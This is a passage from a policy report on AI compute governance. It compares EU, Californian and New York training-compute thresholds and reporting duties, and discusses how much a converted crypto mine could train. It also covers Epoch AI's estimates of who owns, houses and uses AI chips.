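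Egan and Heim saw rented computing as easier to control than exported chips because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. They also thought the reports could warn the government about sudden advances in AI, which would be useful even if every customer was honest. Under their proposal, Lambda would have to identify Anthropic as a very large user at Beacon Point. Under the 2024 rule, Lambda could stop checking once it established that Anthropic was American.

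California came close to imposing a similar duty. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature approved in August 2024, covered anyone operating a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment method and purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would have had to keep the records for seven years, and the state's attorney general could have requested them. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's work promptly.

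Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection, which had little to do with the customer checks, was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people would use them. California's narrower 2025 law left out the customer checks.

The bill's questions about purpose would have had the most effect at Childress. IREN would have had to ask Microsoft whether it planned to train a large model there, and Microsoft, if it also counted as an operator, would have had to ask its own customers. California may not have been able to enforce this against an Australian company's site in Texas. The duty would also have worked badly if Microsoft didn't yet know who would use the chips. Microsoft might have been able to say only that some of its customers would probably train a large model, and IREN would have had no easy way to find out more.

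Neither proposal would add much at Corsicana, because Anthropic may have no cloud provider there to check it. If a developer trains on its own machines, a government has to put the duty on the developer itself.

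## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place obligations on a developer once it has used more than a set number of operations, called a compute threshold, to train a model. The developer counts the operations itself. None of the three laws requires the owner of a site, or of the chips in it, to report anything about the models trained there. For a little over a year, the United States also had an order that required companies to report large clusters of AI chips, whatever the chips were used for.

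### Europe: 10²⁵ operations and two weeks to report

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm across the European market. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's copy of the law as it stood in July 2026, requires the Commission to presume that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation.

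The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also use other criteria to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and it must publish a list of all models classified this way.

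The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out how to count the computation used in training. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A developer should estimate its total before the main training run starts, since it has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how much computation it will use. It reports the total to two significant figures and explains the method. The Commission allows an error of up to 30%. It doesn't list the site or the chips' owner among the details to report, though a developer that bases its estimate on hardware would probably reveal how many chips it used.

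Developers can choose between two methods. One is the chip-based calculation used for Saltbush's hall. The other, for a common type of language model, is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a small language model using 370,000 H100 hours. At half the chip's peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the training took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifteenth of the threshold.

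The total includes the main run and any fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. It also includes the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. The developer can leave out tests of the model and experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge. If it trained the model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, it can also leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

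A company that fine-tunes another developer's model takes on duties of its own only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original developer did. If it can't find out or estimate how much the developer used, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025 the Commission thought few companies would reach these levels for now.

The Act covers models that developers make available in the EU, wherever they trained them. It would cover a model trained at Childress and sold to customers in Paris, but apparently not one trained at Boden in Sweden and sold only in the United States. Developers of systemic-risk models must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, which is the closest the Act comes to regulating the buildings. A developer that rents its computing would have to impose some of these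 security requirements on its suppliers by contract.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, request access to a model for testing and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

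### California and New York: 10²⁶ operations

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high as the EU's. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards whatever worked.

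A developer must publish certain information when it releases such a model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The threshold determines which companies have duties, but developers don't have to file their operation counts, so Californian officials wouldn't routinely learn how close a developer was to it.

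New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators first passed covered only models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced these criteria with California's definition. A developer's revenue, rather than its use of computing, now determines whether it has the extra duties of a "large" developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The department might use that power to ask for training totals.

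The New York law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Training a model at Lake Mariner could therefore bring a developer under the law even if nobody in New York used the model. This will rarely matter, because almost any large developer will have customers in the state.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
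|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Another company's fine-tuning | New duties above a third of the original computation | New duties apparently only if that company itself uses over 10²⁶ | Apparently the same as California |
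| Does the developer report its total? | Yes | No | Not under the Act itself |
| Does the site owner report? | No | No | No |

### A reporting duty that came with the chips

President Biden's executive order 14110 instead required any company that acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster to tell the Commerce Department where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical peak speed of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

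A company had to report its cluster whether it used the chips to train a model or to run a chatbot. It didn't have to know anything about its customers' work, which would have made this duty much easier to comply with than the training report Commerce proposed for cloud companies.

A company that was only a landlord would probably have escaped this duty too. At Denton, CoreWeave would have had to report the chips. At Childress, the duty would have fallen to IREN, but whether it applied would have depended on the details of the definition. The chips in Horizon 1 have a combined peak of about 9.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, just under the threshold. Two such buildings joined into one cluster, which IREN's design allows, would be well over it.

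The same order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Officials could have compared these reports with the ones on computing clusters. If a company had reported a cluster capable of passing 10²⁶ operations in a few weeks, and no developer had reported using it for training, officials could have asked the company how it was being used. Regulators in Europe, California and New York receive reports only from developers, so they cannot make this comparison.

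### What a 200-megawatt mine could train

Suppose a company fills a former crypto mine with AI chips. The mine has 200 megawatts of utility capacity, about as much as the site Hut 8 seems to be clearing for its December tenant.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1.4 MW from the grid for each MW that reaches the computers | 143 MW |
| Chips | 864 H100e per MW of IT power | 123,000 H100e |
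| Peak speed | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second per H100e | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Speed achieved | 30% of peak | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | All chips train one model without stopping | 1.6 days |
| Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | The same | 16 days |

The first assumption is Epoch AI's default for sites not run by hyperscalers. The second is a ratio Epoch AI calculated for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. The 30% is a guess, and is more generous than the assumption for Saltbush's hall, which is equivalent to 20% of the 8-bit peak. At that rate, the site would pass the European threshold in 2.4 days and the American one in 24 days.

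The result also depends on the type of chip and the kind of arithmetic. An H100 in a data centre draws about 1,453 watts, including its share of the other equipment, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The newer GB200 draws 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. The table uses the same 143 megawatts and 30%, and its last column shows how much IT power a site would have needed to reach the old cluster threshold.

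| Chips and arithmetic | Site total (H100e) | Days to 10²⁵ | Days to 10²⁶ | IT power at 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene ratio, 8-bit | 123,000 | 1.6 | 16 | 58 MW |
| Abilene ratio, 16-bit | 123,000 | 3.2 | 32 | 117 MW |
| H100s only, 8-bit | 98,000 | 2.0 | 20 | 73 MW |
| GB200s only, 8-bit | 173,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 42 MW |

The chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so training takes twice as long. Training a given model still requires the same number of operations, and the European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. The old American order didn't specify a precision, so a company with 80 megawatts of chips could have argued about whether it had to report them.

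Under all of these variations, one mid-sized former mine can pass either threshold in about a month or less. In 90 days, a developer could pass 10²⁵ with about 2.5 megawatts of IT power, and 10²⁶ with about 25 megawatts. The old cluster duty would not have applied to either setup. On Saltbush's assumptions, HIVE's 504 chips in Manitoba would need about eight and a half months to reach the European threshold.

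### One large model, many small ones, or none

In 90 days the 200-megawatt site could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could use this computation to train one model far above every threshold, 50 models that each passed the European threshold, or several hundred smaller models below all the thresholds. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, with about twice the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4. A site with 98,000 H100s could do six such runs at once.

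The developer might also train very little there. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. If both proportions held at the 200-megawatt site, final training runs would use less than 36 of its 143 megawatts on average. Many of the experiments wouldn't count towards the European total, because they improve the model only through what the staff learn from them.

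### Does the amount of training still predict what a model can do?

Lawmakers chose training computation because models trained with more of it had usually turned out more capable. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend the choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent. A high threshold also leaves small companies alone, since they can't afford that much computing. Heim and Koessler accept that training computation is an imperfect guide to risk. They want regulators to use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then to base safety requirements on tests and risk assessments. The EU's procedure is fairly close to this, since a developer can contest the classification with evidence about its model.

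Sara Hooker (2024) is much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She points out that some small models outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when a model is used can make it more capable without adding much to its training compute. Hooker expects any fixed threshold to go out of date quickly. She prefers thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

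Hooker's first point has held up well. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace continued, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from the end of 2023 with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The 200-megawatt site could perform that much computation in under two hours. The estimate is rough and concerns how well models predict text, so it may not apply to the abilities regulators worry about.

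Reasoning models have weakened the link further. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they use much more computation per question, none of which counts as training. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, built on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold, and the reinforcement learning that produced R1 added comparatively little. R1 nevertheless roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

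Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than the weaker GPT-4.5, mainly because reinforcement learning was giving better returns than a larger initial training run. They expected training totals to grow again with later models.

Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that thresholds based on training computation will stop working if developers get most of their gains from computation at the time of use. He is less sure what will happen if the extra computation goes into reinforcement learning. The Californian law explicitly counts this computation and the European Commission's rules appear to count most of it, so training totals could become more informative again.

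The European threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer especially advanced. Bertuzzi reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026), and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The threshold was unchanged in July, and there is no sign that the Commission has amended it since.

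Raising the threshold would spare companies with middling models, but it would leave a model like R1 even further below it. The Commission can classify such a model individually, but California has no equivalent power. *California SB 53* (2025) concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that another law may then be needed.

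Heim and Koessler's modest case for compute thresholds still seems right. The biggest developers use so much compute for training that a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations will cover their main models, and a regulator needs a simple way to decide which companies to deal with. But a threshold is a poor way to rank models by danger, and it is getting worse at identifying the dangerous models just behind the leaders.

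### Who could check a developer's figure

A developer near the threshold has a reason to underreport its training compute, and no other company has all the records. Suppose a developer trains a model on H100s rented at a converted crypto mine. It tells the Commission it used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, but officials suspect the true figure is 3 × 10²⁵.

The site owner could supply meter readings, which can clear a developer but can hardly prove that it lied. On the assumptions in the first table, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 16,000 megawatt-hours of IT energy. If the whole site had used only 5,000 megawatt-hours during the training period, the suspicion would be wrong. If it had used 100,000, as a busy site of this size does in a month, either figure would be possible.

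The chip owner's invoices would show how many chips there were and how fast they could run. The cloud operator's bills would be more useful, because they also show how many hours the developer had the chips for. If the developer had 20,000 H100s for 20 days, the chips would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP even at 20% of their 8-bit peak, so the reported 8 × 10²⁴ would look too low. But the developer could reply that half the time went to experiments that don't count, and the operator usually couldn't disprove this.

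To settle the matter, officials would need the developer's training logs. They could also ask for the number of parameters and tokens, calculate the total computation from these, and check it against the hardware records. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's size, training time, computation and energy use, and to give this information on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A developer could falsify all of it, but the false figures would have to agree with each other and with its suppliers' bills.

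Cumulative totals make outside checks harder. A developer might do the main run at Denton, do the reinforcement learning at Childress and generate training data somewhere else, so no single operator's records would give the total. When a model writes text for later training, the chips are doing inference, so an operator watching the network traffic could easily mistake the work for a chatbot serving customers. Under the Commission's rules, this work counts as training if the data stay private.

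The Commission's new powers are aimed at the company that offers the model, so the Commission would probably have to ask the developer, rather than CoreWeave or Core Scientific, for the suppliers' bills. California and New York would presumably need to open an investigation before they could demand records from a supplier.

Some of the developer's employees know the real compute total, so they may be a better source than any of these companies. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report that their company has broken the law, but it protects only staff who work on serious safety risks, and the engineer who keeps the training logs may not be one of them.

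## Epoch AI's estimates of who owns, houses and uses AI chips

No government publishes a list of large AI clusters or of the companies that use them, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI produces the most detailed public estimates, with separate datasets on the owners of AI chips, the data centres that house them and the developers that use them. A converted mine can appear under a different company's name in each, or not appear at all.

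### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI bases its ownership figures on how many chips the main designers have sold. *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and estimates their sales mostly from reported revenue and average prices. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because Nvidia publishes a good deal about its sales, and the Amazon figures are the least reliable. The estimates include old chips that have gone out of service, but there are too few of those to matter much.

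Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners. Until the end of 2025, Google kept all of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and Amazon kept its Trainium chips, so the owners of those chips are easy to identify. The owners of Nvidia's chips are harder to identify because Nvidia has far more customers, sells to many of them through server makers such as Dell, and rarely says who bought what. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset explains how it divides Nvidia's sales among buyers.

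Epoch AI's estimates start from what Nvidia tells investors. For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud companies made up about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta would bring the share of all five hyperscalers to up to 60%.

Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google for 5.6%. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was slightly higher, at about 21%.

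The researchers checked the estimates against capital spending. The analysts' figures implied that Meta bought about 11% of Nvidia's data centre products in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, a smaller part of Meta's capital spending would have gone to Nvidia, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI that year. The researchers thought this unlikely and raised their estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

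Hyperscalers seem to pay 5% to 10% less per chip than smaller clouds, so their share of chip revenue understates their share of chips. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. When *h* is one half, this ratio is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts slightly. It then repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs and publishes the median result.

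Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google alone about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100 equivalents. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the exact percentages depend on the version of the data, but the rise is similar in both.

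Roughly a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold belongs to owners that the dataset doesn't list separately. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so this group has over 3 million. Dozens of neoclouds probably own most of that capacity, and the rest belongs to government-backed projects outside the United States, research laboratories and companies such as Tesla. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. IREN is in this group.

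### Are the largest owners pulling ahead?

Nvidia's results for the quarter to January 2026 seem to point the other way. Its data centre revenue rose 22% from the previous quarter, and Nvidia said that customers other than the five hyperscalers had led the growth. The hyperscalers made up slightly over half of that revenue. Nvidia gave no figure for their share in the previous quarter, but if it was 60% then and 53% in this one, as Epoch AI assumes, their purchases grew by about 8% and everyone else's by about 43%.

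Both trends can be real, because the 71% covers several years of sales by five chip designers, while Nvidia was describing three months of its own sales. Hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity but nearly all of the TPUs and Trainium chips, so their share of total computing capacity rises when those chips sell well. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, twice the computing capacity shipped in the previous quarter.

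Google no longer keeps all of its TPUs. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of them, and Epoch AI's researchers expected Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of those made in 2026. Counting every TPU as Google's would now overstate how concentrated ownership is.

When IREN orders Nvidia chips for its contract with Microsoft, the chips add to the share held by owners that Epoch does not list individually, but Microsoft decides how to use them. Some of the growth among Nvidia's other customers must therefore come from hyperscalers renting chips they might otherwise have bought. Ownership became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025. It may have spread out a little in 2026, but control over how the chips are used has probably spread out less.

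### Chips smuggled to China

Some of the unlisted chips are probably in China. Chinese companies officially owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100e by then, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, a total of about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from a single case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro. The researchers reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got a median of about 530,000. The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might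 sell, and gives about 700,000.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling has been uncovered, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It chose a central value of about 25% partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply well to chip smuggling. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk had earlier estimated smuggling at 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is close to this, but the two aren't independent because both build on 2024 work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

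If smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100e, they would make up about a fifth of the unlisted Nvidia capacity and raise the Chinese share of the world total to 8% or 9%. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records and Chinese production figures that about 10% of chips end up in China and 72% in the United States. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### How Epoch AI counted CoreWeave's chips

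CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, and it publishes enough about its power capacity for Epoch AI to estimate directly how many chips it has. This method is useful for converted mines because landlords announce a site's power capacity but usually not how many chips it holds.

CoreWeave reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase of 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts works out to 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all the new chips were H100s or the closely related H200s, so this figure supports the 1,453 watts that Epoch AI calculates for an H100 from specifications.

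In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and installed them between about five weeks and three months after Nvidia recorded the sale. It then divided the added capacity among H100s and H200s, B200s at 2,080 watts each and B300s at 2,258 watts each. This gave about 247,000 new chips and a total of 497,000, equivalent to 781,000 H100s.

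Epoch AI checked its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet in two ways. At typical rental prices, with customers using the chips 80% of the time, the fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Epoch AI also applied the Abilene ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt, which gives CoreWeave 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the main estimate.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, which looks too narrow. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power each newer chip needs, but not the assumption that CoreWeave bought the average mix. If it got more than its share of the newest chips, the true figure could easily be higher. Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet switched on would bring the total to about 852,000 H100e. (The write-up gives this extra stock as 79,000 chips, but its own totals imply about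 23,000, so the larger number may be a count in H100e.)

The conversion from megawatts depends heavily on the type of chip. Except for the ratio at Abilene, the table uses the power figures in the documentation for Epoch AI's users dataset.

| Chips | IT power per chip (watts) | H100e per chip | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |
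| Abilene, as estimated in March 2026 | – | – | 864 |
| OpenAI's likely Nvidia mix, end of 2025 | – | – | 945 |
| Google's TPUs, recent generations | – | – | 1,009 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,211 |

A landlord who announces 100 megawatts could be housing from 69,000 to 121,000 H100e. Two chips with the same H100e score can also perform differently, for instance because one has more memory or faster links to other chips.

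### Satellite images, permits and fans

The second dataset covers individual sites. Its *Methodology* explains that Epoch AI's researchers find data centres through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then buy satellite images of them. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre usually has rows of cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and a substation. A bitcoin mine may have a substation but no generators, so new generators and chillers beside an old mining hall are good evidence of a conversion.

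Cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts.

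Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment doesn't always work well. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

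Permits supply some of the missing information. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit gives their number and size. Building permits can show how many halls a company plans. But local governments differ in what they publish, and companies change their plans.

Outsiders can learn a lot about Core Scientific's Denton site from filings and satellite images. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* uses a state construction filing to date the start of the conversion to November 2024. A satellite image from 23 February 2026 showed the three northern buildings largely finished and the first southern hall nearly ready, and the company confirmed this to investors a week later. By early July, images showed no more construction at the seven buildings, which Epoch AI estimates at 262 megawatts and 253,000 H100e. Another filing describes a $110 million project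 to fit out an eighth building by May 2027, which would add 20 megawatts.

The site's estimated cost of $9.9 billion is less reliable, because Epoch AI applies the same $38 million per megawatt to every site. That figure includes $12 million for construction, but Core Scientific's accounts suggest that it spent less than half that much per megawatt on its conversions.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a dataset of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026 the dataset covered 86 sites with 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate.

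Many data centres under 100 megawatts are missing from Epoch AI's data. Small former crypto mines are especially likely to be missing, since companies like HIVE and Hyperscale Data get little press coverage and have only a few tens of megawatts at a site. Each site adds little to the world total, but together they could hold a significant amount of computing capacity.

### What an image can't settle

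In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they don't show how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images can't show the chips inside a building, but defends them as a check on construction. It examines a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and finds that company announcements didn't always match what was at the sites.

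Epoch AI's changing estimates for Lake Mariner support both positions. In July 2026, Epoch AI projected that TeraWulf's site would reach 436 megawatts and 1,046,000 H100e. Its *Anthropic Lake Mariner*, updated in August, projects 378 megawatts and 527,000 H100e. Projected power fell by only 13%, probably because the new version leaves out the buildings that Fluidstack doesn't rent. Projected computing capacity roughly halved, so most of that change must come from a different assumption about the chips. Throughout, Epoch AI had a fairly good idea of the buildings but knew much less about the chips inside them.

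Estimates of a site's chips based on power capacity alone can be badly wrong. Cleanview, which tracks American data centres by power capacity, puts IREN's Childress site first on its map's list, at 750 megawatts, and Riot's Milam County site (the Rockdale mine) second, at 700. At 864 H100e per megawatt, the two sites would hold more than 1.2 million H100e. But by early autumn 2026, Microsoft had accepted only about 50 megawatts at Childress and AMD was renting 25 at Rockdale, enough for about 65,000 H100e. Much of the remaining power was for mining.

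### The five largest developers

The third dataset estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers use, whoever owns the chips. These are Epoch AI's figures for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
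| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI bases its estimate for OpenAI on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. The researchers assume that this probably means IT power, and convert it to chips much as they did for CoreWeave. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

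The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in how its rival looks. That would be 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the difference, including cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, provides some support for the estimate. It had about 470,000 H100e at the time, and Anthropic probably uses most or all of it.

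The researchers have a good idea of what AI chips Google and Meta own, but they have to guess how many go to each company's AI laboratory, because both companies also use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show.

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to install, perhaps 16 million of these were running, and the five developers would have used about 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers would have used about half. Either way, a large part of the world's AI computing capacity went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses.

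### Where a converted mine appears

Epoch AI's *FAQ* informally describes ownership as control of the chips. When a developer rents computing from a cloud company, the chips count as the cloud company's. Landlords count only if they also own chips. This is why former crypto mines barely appear in the ownership figures, even though they now house hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

| Site | Owner of the land or buildings | Owner of the chips | Main user |
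|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | Core Scientific | CoreWeave | OpenAI (likely) |
| Childress, Texas (Microsoft contract) | IREN | IREN, counted under "other" | Microsoft or its customers |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf's landlord and subsidiaries | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic (likely) |
| Cipher's halls for Amazon | Cipher | Amazon, presumably | Amazon or its customers |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (never a mine) | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |

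How much AI computing lies outside the five hyperscalers therefore depends on whether you count by land, chips or use. Denton is outside on all three counts. At Childress, the land and chips are outside, but Microsoft controls their use. At New Carlisle, an independent developer uses Amazon's chips on Amazon's land. The hyperscalers owned 71% of the chips at the end of 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e, or 22% of what was running. OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of their share from hyperscalers.

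Epoch AI's entry for Denton gives outsiders their first real clue, though a weak one, to who uses the site. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a plan to rent computing there to OpenAI, but CoreWeave could have changed the plan or could divide the campus among several customers.

The likely owner of the chips at Lake Mariner is a company called AI XPV Platform, which doesn't appear in TeraWulf's published agreement with Google. It may be one of the unnamed equipment "providers" mentioned in the agreement. The chips are TPUs, so a dataset that assigned every TPU to Google would list the wrong owner for them.

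### How much capacity the miners have promised

The miners' contracts give a rough idea of how large the sector could become. Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) reports the following totals from the research firm Bernstein, as of 23 July 2026. The last column uses Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt.

| Company | Contracted IT power (MW) | H100e if fully built |
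|---|---|---|
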